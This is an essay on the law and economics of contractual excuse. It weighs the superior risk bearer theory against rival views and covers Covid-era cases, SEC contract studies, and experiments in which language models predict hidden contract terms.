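Johnston (2025) argues in *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse* that a broad excuse leads to the opposite mistake. Risk-averse companies put more money into a deal when they can count on the other side's promise, and a broad excuse makes them hold back. A buyer with full insurance may prepare too much, and one that can't predict what a court will excuse may prepare too little. With a 2% risk, preparing too little seems the more serious worry, since doubt about the courts can reduce the value of a promise by much more than 2%.

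Victor Goldberg, another economist of contract law, made a different argument for excuse, which is that it encourages the buyer to look for a cheap substitute after the event. A buyer that expects the producer to cover its whole loss has little reason to look, but if the court excuses the producer, the buyer pays for its own delay or carelessness. Sykes did not think this justified the doctrine, because damages law already encourages the search. It denies compensation for losses that the buyer could reasonably have avoided, and where damages depend on the market price, a buyer that finds something cheaper keeps the saving. Excuse adds an incentive only where a court can't tell how hard the buyer looked. If that were a good enough reason to cancel damages, it would also apply to many ordinary breaches.

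### The leading cases

In the second part of his article, Sykes examined the leading decisions and remained sceptical. His model helps to show why they are hard to defend on grounds of risk. A judge would need to know how risk-averse each side was, how they had split the gains, and how much, if at all, the price had been reduced in return for an excuse. Judges rarely have evidence on any of this. In *Mishara*, for example, the court pointed the jury to the history of labour trouble, which helps to show whether the companies could have foreseen a picket line but not how risk-averse either of them was.

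The Fourth Circuit's decision to release Westinghouse from its promise to remove a Florida utility's used nuclear fuel looks especially weak by this standard. Someone still had to store the fuel, so excusing Westinghouse mostly determined who would pay. Westinghouse was a large manufacturer with many other contracts, about as close to risk-neutral as any promisor in the casebooks. Its loss was large, but in Sykes's model the size of a loss is a reason to move it only if the producer is the more risk-averse party.

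*Taylor v Caldwell* comes closer to his favourable case. The concert promoter and the music hall's owner may well have been about equally averse to risk, and after the fire the contract could not be performed. The ruling also left each with part of the loss. But the model's result depends on how the £100 a day divided the expected profit between them, which nobody knows.

### Assigning risks that nobody has thought of

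Triantis (2000) argues in *Unforeseen Contingencies. Risk Allocation in Contracts* that parties can allocate a risk they don't know about by assigning the broad category that contains it. They may never have thought of a flood at a particular factory, but they can still agree that the seller bears any rise in the cost of supplies, whatever causes it. This is a reply to defenders of excuse, who can object that a promisor can't ask for a higher price to cover an event neither party imagined, so it seems wrong to treat the promisor as having accepted the risk.

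They can also put a rough price on the category. A seller that reviews twenty years of supply costs will find several jumps, some from causes nobody foresaw. It can estimate how often costs rise by half without listing the possible causes of the next jump. A fixed price can work as a broad assignment of this kind, which is how the Seventh Circuit treated the fixed price in *Carbon County*. The firm that wanted 500 machine parts could similarly agree with its AI provider to pay for any increase in the price of goods, whatever the cause.

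Triantis's argument is a good answer to the claim that unforeseen risks are impossible to allocate, but it doesn't show that parties who wrote only a price meant to allocate all of them. In Posner's example of the blighted crop, one could describe the risk as "higher costs", which the grower's price covers, or as "destruction of the crop", which it may not. The argument works best where the contract names the category of risk. Past costs are also a poor guide to an event much larger than any on record.

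### Limiting courts to the text

Schwartz and Scott's 2003 article makes the most thorough case for having judges stick to the written contract. Their case covers only contracts between firms, meaning corporations with at least five employees, limited partnerships, and professional partnerships such as law firms. They think the law for such contracts should do nothing except help the parties maximise their joint gains. They consider fairness between firms a futile goal because firms will contract out of any fair rule that reduces those gains.

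When firms disagree about what their contract means, Schwartz and Scott would have the court look at a narrow set of evidence: the contract, an account of what each side did, a dictionary, and the judge's general knowledge. Unless the firms asked for more, the court would leave out earlier drafts, testimony about the negotiations, industry custom and the parties' past dealings. They defend this with a simple equation:

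firm's gain under the court's reading = gain under the correct reading + error

Courts' errors in reading contracts average zero because courts have no general bias toward buyers or sellers. More evidence makes large errors less likely but doesn't change the average, and it costs money. Suppose the correct reading is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and a court that sees only narrow evidence is equally likely to choose a reading worth $15,000 or $25,000. Wider evidence would always produce the $20,000 reading but would cost the buyer another $3,000 for lawyers and documents. A risk-neutral buyer prefers the narrow evidence, which gives it $20,000 on average instead of $17,000. Schwartz and Scott acknowledge that a firm may prefer wider evidence when its survival depends on the contract, or when it plans to use the same new form many times.

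That equation covers only the words the parties wrote. When a contract doesn't address an unforeseen event, the court needs a default rule. Schwartz and Scott set demanding conditions for a good one. It should deal with only a few possible situations, be simple, and suit many different kinds of parties. One version of excuse meets these conditions. The common law releases a seller if a fire destroys the factory where it was going to make specialised goods. This rule is easy to apply because either there was a fire or there wasn't. It also suits most parties, because buyers generally know their own potential losses better than sellers do and so can better insure against them.

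This is Posner and Rosenfield's reasoning, and it leads to the same result. But Schwartz and Scott use it once, to write a rule for a whole class of cases, rather than have judges compare the two parties in every dispute.

Schwartz and Scott think the approach soon fails beyond the simple case of a fire. Floods, shortages and new regulations also prevent sellers from delivering, and sellers differ in how well they could have prepared for each. Some can still deliver part of the order, or supply some customers but not others. Rules for every combination would be very expensive to draft, so section 2-615 uses a standard, impracticability, and leaves courts to apply it afterwards. Schwartz and Scott object that a seller in the middle of a crisis needs to know then whether it may stop performing, and can't tell from the word "impracticable". They also argue that the vagueness creates moral hazard,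 because a seller whose costs have risen has an incentive to claim that performance has become impracticable, and the more money is at stake, the more likely it is to resolve its doubts in its own favour.

Firms that want to be excused from performing when circumstances change usually write a detailed force majeure clause. The practice is old. Schwartz and Scott quote an agreement under which Michelangelo was to produce fifteen marble statues for the cathedral in Siena. It suspended his deadline if war with Pisa or a diversion of the River Arno held up the marble from Carrara, or if he fell ill.

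From this they draw a stronger conclusion. Firms could write "the seller is excused if performance becomes impractical" with almost no effort. So if their contract has no such sentence, a court should infer that the firms rejected the idea and preferred to renegotiate from the written terms when circumstances changed.

It is hard to infer that much from a contract's silence. Section 2-615 already supplies the standard, so firms that liked it would not need to write it down, and their contracts would look the same as those of firms that had rejected it. The popularity of force majeure clauses is better evidence, but it supports a narrower conclusion. A firm that writes a detailed list of excusing events dislikes the vague standard but clearly wants to be excused for some things.

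In *Obsolescence* (2021), Schwartz and Scott also warn that default rules can outlive the problems they were written to solve. Common law courts produced few default rules and updated them slowly as commerce changed. A rule that correctly identifies the cheaper insurer today could therefore be wrong in twenty years, unless courts find a faster way to supply missing terms, perhaps with the help of language models.

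### Covid and the courts

During the pandemic, governments closed businesses, tenants stopped paying rent, and a number of legal scholars argued that the excuse doctrines should release the tenants. Johnston read the resulting decisions and found that courts almost never excused anyone, and when they did, it was generally because a force majeure clause covered the lockdown. New York courts, whose law commercial parties choose most often, in practice default to no excuse at all. Johnston adds that no judicial opinion has ever applied Posner and Rosenfield's test.

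He thinks the courts' reluctance makes economic sense. A buyer signs a fixed-price contract to avoid the risk that the market price will rise, and excusing the seller can put that risk back on the buyer. Suppose a buyer fixes a price of $100, and an embargo then raises the market price to $160. If the embargo also excuses the seller, the buyer loses its protection when it needs it. If the cause is instead a fire at the seller's factory, the buyer can probably still get the goods elsewhere for about $100, so excusing the seller costs the buyer little. On this reasoning, courts should be most reluctant to excuse sellers for events that move the whole market. The official comments to section 2-615 partly conflict with this conclusion, since they list war and embargo among the causes of shortage that can justify an excuse.

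A narrow default also makes the promisor ask for any release it wants. The buyer then learns of the risk, can charge for taking it on, and can spend less on preparations that might be wasted. Johnston argues that under a broad and uncertain default, neither side can work out what the promise is worth, and it may be hard to find wording that reliably stops a judge from excusing the promisor.

The Covid decisions are better evidence of what judges do than that it is efficient. They may also make the law look more predictable than it was. Givati, Kaplan and Listokin (2024) found that the pandemic led to a wave of renegotiation instead of litigation, and that excuse remained "as vague and ambiguous as ever". Lando (2024) makes a similar point using law firms' summaries of the lease cases, which disagreed about how courts were ruling. One firm reported that most courts had left the burden on the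 tenant. A rule can guide people's plans only if their lawyers can tell them what it is, so this disagreement matters even if, as Johnston could reply, the firms would have agreed had they read more cases. The decisions also leave out the disputes that people renegotiated, which may have included some of the best claims for excuse.

### Strict enforcement also allocates the loss

Refusing to excuse anyone puts every risk that the contract leaves out on the promisor, who is sometimes the worse party to bear it. In the earlier example of the grower and the grain elevator, strict enforcement wastes $800 on every contract when no useful precaution is available, unless the parties write a clause. If the grower can treat the seed cheaply, strict enforcement puts the risk on the right party. The written contract could be identical in both cases, so a court that reads only the text can't tell them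 apart.

Johnston would answer that it doesn't need to. A grower who could save $800 with a clause should be willing to pay a lawyer less than that to write it. He also argues that liability usually puts the risk on the superior risk bearer, because the promisor is normally the party best able to forecast the problem and guard against it. So he disagrees with Posner and Rosenfield mainly about whether judges should look for exceptions.

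The weak point in this answer is that a promisor has to notice a risk before paying to be rid of it. A broad clause like the one Triantis describes helps, but a grower who asks for release from "anything beyond my control" will have to pay for legal disputes over what he could have controlled. Small parties are also the least likely to have a lawyer draft their contracts. A family farm may well fall outside Schwartz and Scott's definition of a firm, as would a self-employed person who gives a task to an AI agent, and Schwartz and Scott do not claim that their conclusions hold for such people.

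The cost of litigation is a better argument for strict enforcement. The crop fails in only 2% of seasons, so a saving of $800 per contract comes to $40,000 for each failure. If the two sides spend more than $40,000 litigating whether the grower is excused, they would have been better off with strict enforcement, even if the court always decides correctly. A lawsuit with expert evidence on each side's costs and insurance could easily cost more than that. A settled rule that crop failure excuses the grower would cost much less to apply and would keep most of the saving, although it would wrongly excuse growers who could cheaply have treated their seed.

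So the economists' case is much stronger against an open-ended test than against a short list of clear excuses, like the one for the burned factory. A court can add to that list only when a kind of event has recurred often enough to show that one side can nearly always bear the risk at lower cost. Judges had generations of failed harvests and burned buildings to learn from, but they don't yet have comparable experience with tasks given to AI agents.

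## The case for excuse on grounds other than relative cost

Several other scholars reject Posner and Rosenfield's comparison of costs but don't conclude that courts should enforce every promise as written. Most would still excuse some promisors, but for a different reason. The economist Michelle White would abolish excuse but let courts set damages below the full amount.

### Losses that nobody will insure

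Posner and Rosenfield thought excuse mattered mainly for outside events that neither party could do much to prevent, so their theory depends heavily on who can insure. Trimarchi (1991), in *Commercial impracticability in contract law*, thought they gave insurance too much weight. Lando explains in *When should contract obligations be relieved under changed circumstances?* (2024) that a company can usually insure against an accident such as a fire, but often can't find affordable cover for a sudden jump in its production costs or for losses from a pandemic. Affordable cover is also hard to find for wars and currency collapses.

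Insurers avoid some of these risks because the losses are correlated, and others because nobody knows the odds. Yuval Procaccia's article *Revisiting the Efficiency Theory of Non-Contemplated Contingencies in Contract Law* (2013) describes an experiment in which Laure Cabantous asked 78 professional actuaries to price cover for two risks. One loss had a 0.2% chance. The other had a chance of either 0.1% or 0.3%, which averages to the same figure. The actuaries added 35% to the average loss for the first risk and 78% for the second. For a possible loss of $100,000, that would mean premiums of $270 and $356. The US Congress created a government flood insurance scheme in 1968 because private insurers could not estimate flood risk.

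Trimarchi therefore argued instead that the main reason to release a promisor is to prevent the disruption that financial distress causes. Suppose a war adds $10 million to a seller's costs, and paying that sum would bankrupt the seller but not the buyer. The bankruptcy would cost another $3 million in legal fees, lost customers and broken contracts with other companies. Excusing the seller avoids that $3 million loss, and the judge doesn't have to work out which party could have bought cheaper insurance when none was available.

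Posner and Rosenfield have a good reply, which is that the $3 million is part of the seller's cost of bearing the risk, so the buyer is the superior risk bearer. On that reading, Trimarchi mostly changes which evidence matters, from the insurance each company could have bought beforehand to the state of its finances afterwards. His approach also gives companies less reason to save for bad years, because a seller with thin reserves is more likely to win an excuse than a competitor that saved.

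Courts seem to care how severe a loss is. The comparison of costs doesn't obviously explain this, since the same party may be the better insurer against both small and large losses. Wagner cites *Mineral Park Land Co. v. Howard* (1916), in which a California court excused a contractor from digging out more earth and gravel because it would have cost 10 or 12 times the usual amount. In *American Trading v. Shell* (1972), a federal appeals court thought an increase of less than a third over the agreed price was too small to justify excuse. Posner and Rosenfield could answer that the cost of bearing a risk grows faster than the loss itself, and that small losses aren't worth a lawsuit.

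These cases only partly support Trimarchi. The judges compared the extra cost with the usual cost or the contract price, not with what the promisor could afford, and Westinghouse was excused despite its size.

Excuse can't prevent financial distress when the whole loss would bankrupt whichever company bore it. Suppose the loss is $10 million, and the seller and the buyer could each survive losing only half of that. Enforcing the contract would bankrupt the seller and excusing the seller would bankrupt the buyer, but an equal split would save both. Givati, Kaplan and Listokin (2024), in *Excuse 2.0*, worry about this situation in an economic crisis, when one bankruptcy can lead to others. They argue that vague excuse law can then be useful, because two companies that can't predict the ruling, and would each go bankrupt if they lost, have a strong reason to settle and share the loss.

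They don't recommend vague law in normal times, when two over-optimistic companies may both go to court expecting to win. In a crisis, the risk that the seller will go bankrupt can also produce a compromise. Even a buyer certain of winning may accept $5 million, because a bankrupt seller might pay much less than the $10 million it owes.

### What both parties took for granted

Bayern reports in Jotwell that Melvin Eisenberg, a contract scholar, thought courts would probably find Posner and Rosenfield's rule impossible to administer, because a judge would have to estimate every cost in the comparison as it stood when the parties signed. Lando describes a similar objection from Michael Trebilcock, who believed that a lawyer can usually find equally persuasive reasons for calling either party the superior risk bearer.

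Eisenberg's alternative needs none of these estimates. He calls it the shared-assumption test, and Eisenberg (2010), in *Impossibility, Impracticability, and Frustration*, restates it. A court should normally grant relief if:

- the parties shared an unspoken assumption that some circumstance was certain to occur, or certain not to occur, during the life of the contract;
- the assumption was wrong; and
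- the mistake would have been a ground for relief if the parties had stated the assumption openly.

*Krell v. Henry* fits this test well. Both men took the coronation procession for granted. If their letters had said that Henry was hiring the rooms to watch it, a court could easily have released him from the contract. He would also win if the King had cancelled the procession permanently, a case that Posner's explanation does not account for well.

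The test also gives a sensible result in the *Carbon County* coal dispute. The two companies had agreed on a minimum price, so they could hardly have regarded stable prices as certain, and the utility gets no relief.

Judges would probably not find the test easier to apply, because they would need evidence of something that neither party said and perhaps neither consciously thought. The "basic assumption" in section 2-615 calls for similar evidence, and Prance's review of the cases is not encouraging. Victor Goldberg criticised Eisenberg's approach in an article subtitled *The Eisenberg Uncertainty Principle*. Eisenberg replied that most of Goldberg's points were about claims that Eisenberg had never made.

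Posner and Rosenfield could also accept the first two conditions and still ask why the promisee should bear the loss. A mistaken shared assumption shows that the parties didn't bargain over a risk, but not what they would have agreed to if they had. The third condition refers the judge to the law on openly stated assumptions, which also needs a justification. Still, the test could help distinguish the risks that a fixed price covers from those it doesn't, a problem that comparing costs leaves unresolved.

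*Contractual Accidents* (Procaccia 2008) offers a reason why parties who made the same mistake might want the contract to end. In the usual economic model, the parties can list every possible future and attach a probability to each, so no event is truly unforeseen. In Procaccia's model, they know their list may be incomplete. They can't estimate the chance or size of whatever is missing, and they don't know enough to investigate it, but they can still have a preference about what the law should do if a missing event occurs.

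Many people dislike odds that they can't estimate, and plan for the worst that seems plausible. Suppose a buyer and a seller would each gain $10,000 from a deal if all goes well, but each fears a 12% chance that something unimagined will instead cost it $100,000. If courts enforce the contract whatever happens, each expects to lose $3,200 on average and refuses to sign. If courts excuse both sides by cancelling the contract after such an event, each expects to gain $8,800 on average, and a worthwhile deal can go ahead.

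Procaccia's 2013 article partly answers Triantis, who argued that parties can allocate unknown risks by assigning a broad category. It discusses a shipper and a carrier who never think about the Suez Canal closing but can still give the carrier the risk of any misfortune that stops the ship. Procaccia accepts that they can do this but denies that it will always make them better off. Posner and Rosenfield would say, though, that a large carrier should take on unknown risks for a higher fee if they trouble it much less than they trouble the shipper. Procaccia's argument works best when both sides are equally ignorant and equally uneasy about their ignorance.

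### Why a company might refuse a risk it could bear cheaply

Bayern objects to an earlier step, the claim that rational parties would choose the cheaper risk bearer. They may consider more than the cost of this one risk. Nancy Kim gives an example in her 2024 Jotwell review of his book *The Analytical Failures of Law and Economics*. A company may restrict what its negotiators can agree to because it can't fully monitor them, and the restriction may prevent them from getting the best terms in a particular deal.

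The grain elevator example shows how this could happen. Having the elevator bear the risk of crop failure saves $800 per contract when no useful precaution is available. But suppose head office can't easily tell whether an employee accepted the risk in return for a fair price cut or as a favour to a friend. If checking costs $1,000 per contract, the elevator does better to forbid all its buyers from accepting the risk. A judge who looked only at the cost of crop failure would wrongly infer that the elevator would have agreed to bear it.

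A spending limit on an AI purchasing agent could have a similar purpose. It will sometimes block a good purchase, but losing those purchases may cost the firm less than reviewing every order.

Posner and Rosenfield can answer the elevator example fairly well. A default rule leaves employees nothing to negotiate, and so no opportunity to do favours. The elevator might forbid its buyers to write the term and still be happy for courts to supply it. The answer is weaker if a company accepted an expensive risk to win an important customer or to keep the same terms in all its contracts, because a court may not know about either reason.

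Bayern uses the phrase "ungraceful degradation" for economic arguments that lose their force when the real world differs even slightly from the model. That criticism seems too harsh here, because a default rule can be justified despite some exceptions. How many companies want this one is a factual question of the kind Benoliel studied. Bayern's theoretical point is a good reason to doubt that a company agreed to bear a risk just because it could do so at low cost, but a judge can't tell from it what to do instead.

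### Payments between full damages and none

White (1988), in *Contract Breach and Contract Discharge Due to Impossibility*, applied the same theory to ordinary breach and to excuse. On Lando's account, she treated discharge as a breach with zero damages and found that zero is rarely the best amount. She argued that courts should set damages flexibly, considering how the amount affects the promisor's decision to perform, the promisee's preparations and the division of risk. Wagner reads her as holding that courts should never discharge a contract, though in practice a promisor who paid a tenth of the usual damages would be almost excused.

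A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows why the best amount can lie in the middle. Suppose that the cost of bearing risk is proportional to variance, so a party that bears half of a loss has only a quarter of the cost of bearing all of it. Let *a* be the promisor's cost of bearing the whole risk, *b* the promisee's cost of doing so, and *s* the share of the loss that the promisor bears. Their combined cost is

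*a* × *s*² + *b* × (1 − *s*)²

This is lowest when *s* = *b* / (*a* + *b*). If both parties are at all risk-averse, that share is strictly between zero and one.

The parties gain more from dividing the loss when their costs of bearing it are similar. Bearing the whole risk of crop failure costs the grower $900 and the elevator $100. The best division gives the grower 10% of the loss and brings the combined cost to $90, only $10 less than if the elevator bore it all. If the cost were $500 for each of them, an equal split would reduce it from $500 to $250. Assigning the whole loss to one party, as Posner and Rosenfield do, therefore sacrifices little when that party is clearly better placed to bear it, and much more when the two are alike. Sykes's model didn't include dividing the loss, because its courts could only award full damages or discharge the producer.

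Posner and Rosenfield rejected loss sharing because they were thinking about which party should take out insurance. If the elevator can buy the cheaper policy, it should cover the whole loss, and there is no point in the grower buying a second policy for half of it. But this argument has little force for the risks that concerned Trimarchi, which neither party can insure against.

Dividing the loss also affects how much care each side takes. Lando reports that Leon Trakman favoured sharing where both parties can reduce the harm, for example because either can hold larger stocks or the buyer can use several suppliers. Each would then have some reason to act, but less than if it bore the whole loss. Treating the seed reduces the expected loss by $1,500, but a grower who bears half the loss would save only $750. He would pay $400 for the treatment but not $1,000, although both prices are below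 the total reduction in expected loss.

In theory, the promisor could pay full damages to a third party instead of the promisee, an arrangement that Procaccia's later article mentions. Both sides would then lose the full amount and have full reason to take care, but they would also bear twice as much risk between them.

American courts have the authority to divide losses, but Procaccia reports that they hardly ever do. They usually end the contract and order restitution, meaning each side returns what it has received. German courts are more willing to rewrite a contract after circumstances change, and Lando notes that they justify this by a statutory duty of good faith. Camero's *Mission Impracticable* puts both loss allocation and the superior risk bearer test under the heading "Impracticable Solutions".

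The doubt about practicality is reasonable. To find the best fraction, a judge needs to know how risk-averse each party is, but to choose a single bearer, the judge only needs to know which party is more risk-averse. A fixed half share would be easy to apply but would cost the grower and the elevator $250, when the elevator alone could bear the risk for $100. Reliance damages, which White's analysis also suggests, may be a workable compromise. They repay what the promisee spent in preparation but not its lost profit, and a court can calculate much of that spending from receipts.

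### A loss equally costly to both sides

Suppose a mill has promised flour to a bakery at a fixed price. The two companies have the same size and reserves. A war closes a shipping route, and the flour now costs $100,000 more than the contract price. Neither company could have prevented this, and no insurer would have covered it. The chance of this happening was 2%, so the average loss was $2,000. Bearing the whole risk would have cost either company another $500. The total is $2,500 for each, so their costs are tied.

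Posner and Rosenfield could reply that if both companies can bear the loss equally well, the court may as well follow whichever rule is cheapest to apply, which is probably to enforce the contract. That reply would be complete if one company had to bear the whole loss. But on the assumptions used above, an equal split saves $250 per contract, or $12,500 per closure, since the route closes in only 2% of cases. Arguing in court about the right fraction could easily cost more than that, but a rule of equal shares that both companies knew in advance might not.

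Trimarchi's answer would depend on how the war had affected the companies' finances. If the mill could pay $100,000 without serious trouble, he would have little reason to release it. If either company would fail after losing $100,000 but survive losing $50,000, his concern about disruption also favours dividing the loss, because excusing the mill would bankrupt the bakery instead.

A court could decide the case under Eisenberg's test without any of these figures. If both companies took it for granted that the route would stay open, the court would excuse the mill, and the bakery would pay the extra $100,000. If newspapers were already reporting threats to the route when the companies signed, neither could have thought it certain to stay open, and the mill would have to perform. Procaccia's argument also supports excusing the mill, provided that neither company could have put a probability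 such as 2% on the danger.

Excusing the mill doesn't reduce the cost of bearing the risk, because that cost is the same for the bakery. It also removes the bakery's protection against rising prices, which was Johnston's objection to excusing sellers when an event moves the whole market. The result under Eisenberg's test depends on how the judge describes what the companies assumed. They may well have felt certain that ships would keep sailing, but agreeing to a fixed price suggests they knew flour might become more expensive.

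## Can anyone tell what the parties would have agreed?

If asked in court what they would have agreed about the shipping route, the mill and the bakery will each give whichever answer saves it $100,000, so a judge has to infer the hypothetical bargain from other evidence. Under the superior risk bearer theory, a court can work out what the parties would have agreed, and they would have put the loss on whoever could bear it more cheaply. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a skilled reader might correctly predict that a contract makes the buyer pay for delays, even if the only reason for that term is that the seller's lawyers wrote the first draft.

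### Why a term is missing

How much a judge can infer from a gap in a contract depends on why the gap exists. In *Generative Gap Filling*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman draw on decades of earlier scholarship to give three explanations for such gaps.

Sometimes the parties disagree about an event and sign anyway. Agreements to buy companies, for example, often let the buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change", a phrase both sides leave vague because they could not agree on a precise one. A court then has no bargain to reconstruct, and a judge who supplies the missing detail gives one side something it did not win in the negotiations. In other cases the parties understand each other but think writing the term down would cost more than it is worth, or they are happy with the law's default. A court that fills this kind of gap is recovering a real agreement. Or the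 parties may never have thought about the event, which could be an ordinary one like a storm or an unusual one like the container ship blocking the Suez Canal in 2021.

The superior risk bearer theory is mostly about risks the parties overlooked. But a contract that doesn't mention floods looks the same whether the parties overlooked them or left them out on purpose, and even an oversight can result from a sensible decision not to spend time on remote risks. This makes it hard to test the theory by counting clauses.

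### Nearly 2,000 commercial contracts

Posner and Rosenfield predict what rational parties would want, so researchers can compare their prediction with the contracts that companies sign. Benoliel (2020) did this in *The Impossibility Doctrine in Commercial Contracts*, using 1,926 commercial contracts that companies disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He expected most sophisticated companies to avoid the superior risk bearer test because it would be expensive to apply and its results uncertain.

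The companies could keep the ordinary legal rule on impossibility, explicitly adopt the superior risk bearer test, or write a clause that roughly matched that test. According to Bayern's review in Jotwell, a majority kept the ordinary rule. None of the others explicitly adopted the test, and few of their clauses seemed consistent with it. Benoliel concluded that this "casts considerable doubt" on how well the test serves the parties.

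The absence of the formula is weaker evidence than it may seem, because companies that already know who can bear a risk more cheaply have no reason to write a formula for finding out. A grower and a grain elevator would just write that the buyer bears the risk of crop failure. It is also hard to tell whether a specific clause like this puts the loss on the cheaper bearer. One that excuses a seller during strikes does so only if the buyer can insure against strikes, or find other suppliers, for less than the seller can, and contracts rarely contain that information.

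The formula would be most useful as a catch-all for events that the parties haven't listed. They could write it in one sentence, but nobody in the sample did. This suggests that large companies don't want a judge to compare their costs, as Benoliel expected. It is much weaker evidence about whether they want the loss to fall on the party that can bear it at lower cost.

The companies that kept the ordinary rule may have expected courts to apply it sensibly. Suppose a grower and an elevator would gain $800 from having the elevator bear the risk of crop failure, and a lawyer would charge $500 to write the clause. If they think there is a 70% chance that a court would excuse the grower anyway, the clause is worth only 30% of $800, or $240, so they leave it out. Their contract would count as one that had not adopted the model, even though they agree with Posner and Rosenfield. If they expected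 courts never to excuse the grower, the clause would be worth $800 and they would pay for it.

Few companies are likely to have so much confidence in judges, since Johnston found that no judicial opinion has ever applied the test. Still, a court can reach the same result without mentioning the test, as when it excuses a grower whose crop has failed. Companies may also expect to resolve most problems without a court. Givati and colleagues point out that in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted many contracts, contract litigation in the United States fell by more than civil litigation as a whole. The default still affects each side's bargaining position when they renegotiate, but it may not matter enough to justify paying for a better one.

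Inertia is a less convincing explanation. Another study by Benoliel (abstract on Private Law Theory) covered 1,550 contracts disclosed to the SEC. Courts normally interpret a contract partly by how the parties have carried it out, and 80.06% of these contracts had a clause to prevent that. So large companies do reject some defaults, at least where a standard sentence is available. Benoliel argued that the clauses were not arbitrary boilerplate, because they tended to appear alongside related ones, such as restrictions on transferring the contract. But lawyers copying from the same templates would produce that pattern too.

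The share of contracts that keep the default rule on excuse also depends on the sample. Artificial Lawyer's *Growing Concern* (2020) describes a review of 130 contracts from SEC filings, each with at least one Chinese party, and 72% of them had force majeure provisions. Companies from different legal systems may be less willing to rely on a default that only one of them knows well. Over half of the contracts that dealt with the effects of force majeure allowed performance to be suspended temporarily. The seller can then deliver late without paying damages, and the buyer has to accept the delay but still gets the goods. Such a clause is hard to classify as placing the whole risk on either side.

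Companies also shift risk through terms unrelated to excuse. Eric Posner (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Contract Law After Three Decades*, gives the example of sales contracts that tie the price to a market index. The coal contract in *Carbon County* had escalation clauses that worked similarly. A researcher who counted only excuse clauses would miss these terms.

### False and indeterminate predictions

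Eric Posner, a law professor and Richard Posner's son, criticized economic models of contract law more broadly. Simple models, which consider only one or two of the parties' decisions, make definite predictions that turn out to be false. More realistic models consider more decisions, but their predictions depend on quantities that nobody has measured.

He gave an example of a false prediction about excuse. If a seller is risk-averse and the buyer is indifferent to risk, the buyer should insure the seller completely, so that the seller ends up with the same amount whatever happens. But a seller who would have made $10,000 by performing makes nothing if a court excuses it. With a 2% chance of failure, full insurance would mean lowering the price by $200 and having the buyer pay the seller $9,800 whenever the goods could not be delivered, and courts never order buyers to make such payments.

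Posner and Rosenfield could reply that a seller who collected $9,800 for delivering nothing would have little reason to try to deliver, so partial insurance is better. This is a good reply, but it adds the seller's effort to a model about risk. The best amount of insurance then depends on how much the seller's effort responds to money, which is the kind of unmeasured quantity Eric Posner had in mind.

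He also found an inconsistency in how economists treat courts. An excused seller pays no damages, so it has no incentive to perform even when the goods are worth more to the buyer than they cost to make. A court can prevent this only if it can compare the cost with the value. Yet economists usually defend expectation damages on the assumption that courts can't make that comparison.

Eric Posner's main example of an indeterminate prediction came from elsewhere in contract law. Under *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854, a carrier that breaks its contract owes a customer only for ordinary losses, unless the customer had warned it that the shipment was unusually valuable. Whether this default is better than full compensation depends, among other things, on how many customers have such shipments and how much it costs them to tell the carrier. Nobody had tried to find out, and Posner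 could hardly imagine how anyone would.

Some of the assumptions are also hard to reconcile. Economists often explain gaps in contracts by saying that people can't foresee every event. But some models that rely on this explanation also assume that people can foresee how a default rule would apply to those events, and that they decide what to tell each other accordingly. Eric Posner called these assumptions "jointly implausible". The hypothetical bargain has a related weakness, because a mill and a bakery with perfect foresight might agree to something that the real companies, with their limited attention and their habits, would not.

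Ian Ayres and Richard Craswell, two other contract scholars, pointed out that most economists in the field recommend rules and don't claim to explain existing ones. Eric Posner answered that a recommendation depends on the same unmeasured quantities as an explanation. He accepted that economics might give a judge a useful list of considerations, but suspected that a wise judge would ignore the list if it were long enough. Nearly twenty years later, *A New Theory of Impossibility, Impracticability, and Frustration* still described the excuse doctrines as "a puzzle".

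This criticism is strongest when the parties' costs are close. Ranking two parties takes much less information than measuring their costs exactly. In the earlier example, bearing the risk of crop failure cost the grower $900 and the elevator $100. A judge who estimated the elevator's cost at double the true figure and the grower's at half would still rank them correctly. With the mill and the bakery, whose costs were equal, a small error in either figure would decide the case.

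### Hiding terms from real contracts

Arbel and Hoffman tried to recover the parties' bargain without measuring anyone's costs. They tested whether people or language models could predict a missing term from the rest of the contract. Normally nobody can check such predictions, because there is no record of what the parties would have agreed. Arbel and Hoffman solved this by hiding terms that the parties had written.

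They took three contracts from US court records and invented a dispute about each:

- A talent agency had booked a rapper for a concert, and the artist cancelled after being hurt in a fall. The hidden term gave the agency its commission whatever the reason for the cancellation, unless the agency had been grossly negligent.
- An injured worker had promised a law firm a third of any compensation he received before it filed a complaint. He then accepted $60,000 from his employer without consulting the firm. The hidden term entitled the firm to its full fee.
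- A tea company told its bottle supplier that it expected to need about 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. The hidden term let the supplier charge for stock it was holding because of the buyer's forecast.

Each reader saw the rest of the contract and chose among four outcomes, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The 465 members of the public were right 55% of the time. The 77 law students did slightly better, and the 48 lawyers and judges reached 59%, but the differences between these groups were small enough to be due to chance. Arbel and Hoffman also ran six language models 20 times each. The models averaged 88%, with the weakest scoring 70% and the strongest 100%.

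Results varied a good deal between contracts. Members of the public were right 71% of the time about the law firm's fee but only 32% about the cancelled concert. On the bottle contract, the lawyers did worse than the public. Most of those who got it wrong assumed the tea company owed money only for signed purchase orders, which is probably the usual arrangement but was not what these companies had agreed. The models did no better than the public on this contract.

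Readers who chose the right outcome then answered a second question, about the limits of the hidden term or the amount owed. About 26% of the people got both questions right, compared with 54% for the models and 6.25% for random guessing. The bottle case again led to errors. In 84 runs the models correctly said that the tea company had to pay, but they never chose the right price. They nearly always picked the contract price of $8,516, which appeared near the start of the document. The hidden term let the supplier charge the current market price of $8,950, so a judge who relied on the models would have awarded $434 too little.

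### How much comes from the contract itself

A model could score well just by knowing how such deals usually work. To test for this, Arbel and Hoffman gave the models each contract's title and the dispute, but not the contract itself. They also had the contracts redrafted to favour the other side. Finally, they tested the models on 119 more recent contracts from SEC filings, hiding one important term in each.

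| What the models read | Correct |
|---|---|
| The three original contracts | 88% |
| The title and the dispute only | 68% |
| The three contracts, redrafted to favour the other side | 60% |
| 119 recent contracts | 87% |
| Terms in the 119 that matched the usual default | 94% |
| Terms in the 119 that departed from it | 60% |

Random guessing would earn 25 of the 88 percentage points in the first row. Of the other 63 points, the models still earned 43 when they saw only the title and the dispute. That fits Arbel and Hoffman's estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations and a third from the particular contract. For the law firm's fee and the bottles, the models did as well without the contract as with it. For the cancelled concert, they did little better than chance without it, because that agency's terms were unusual.

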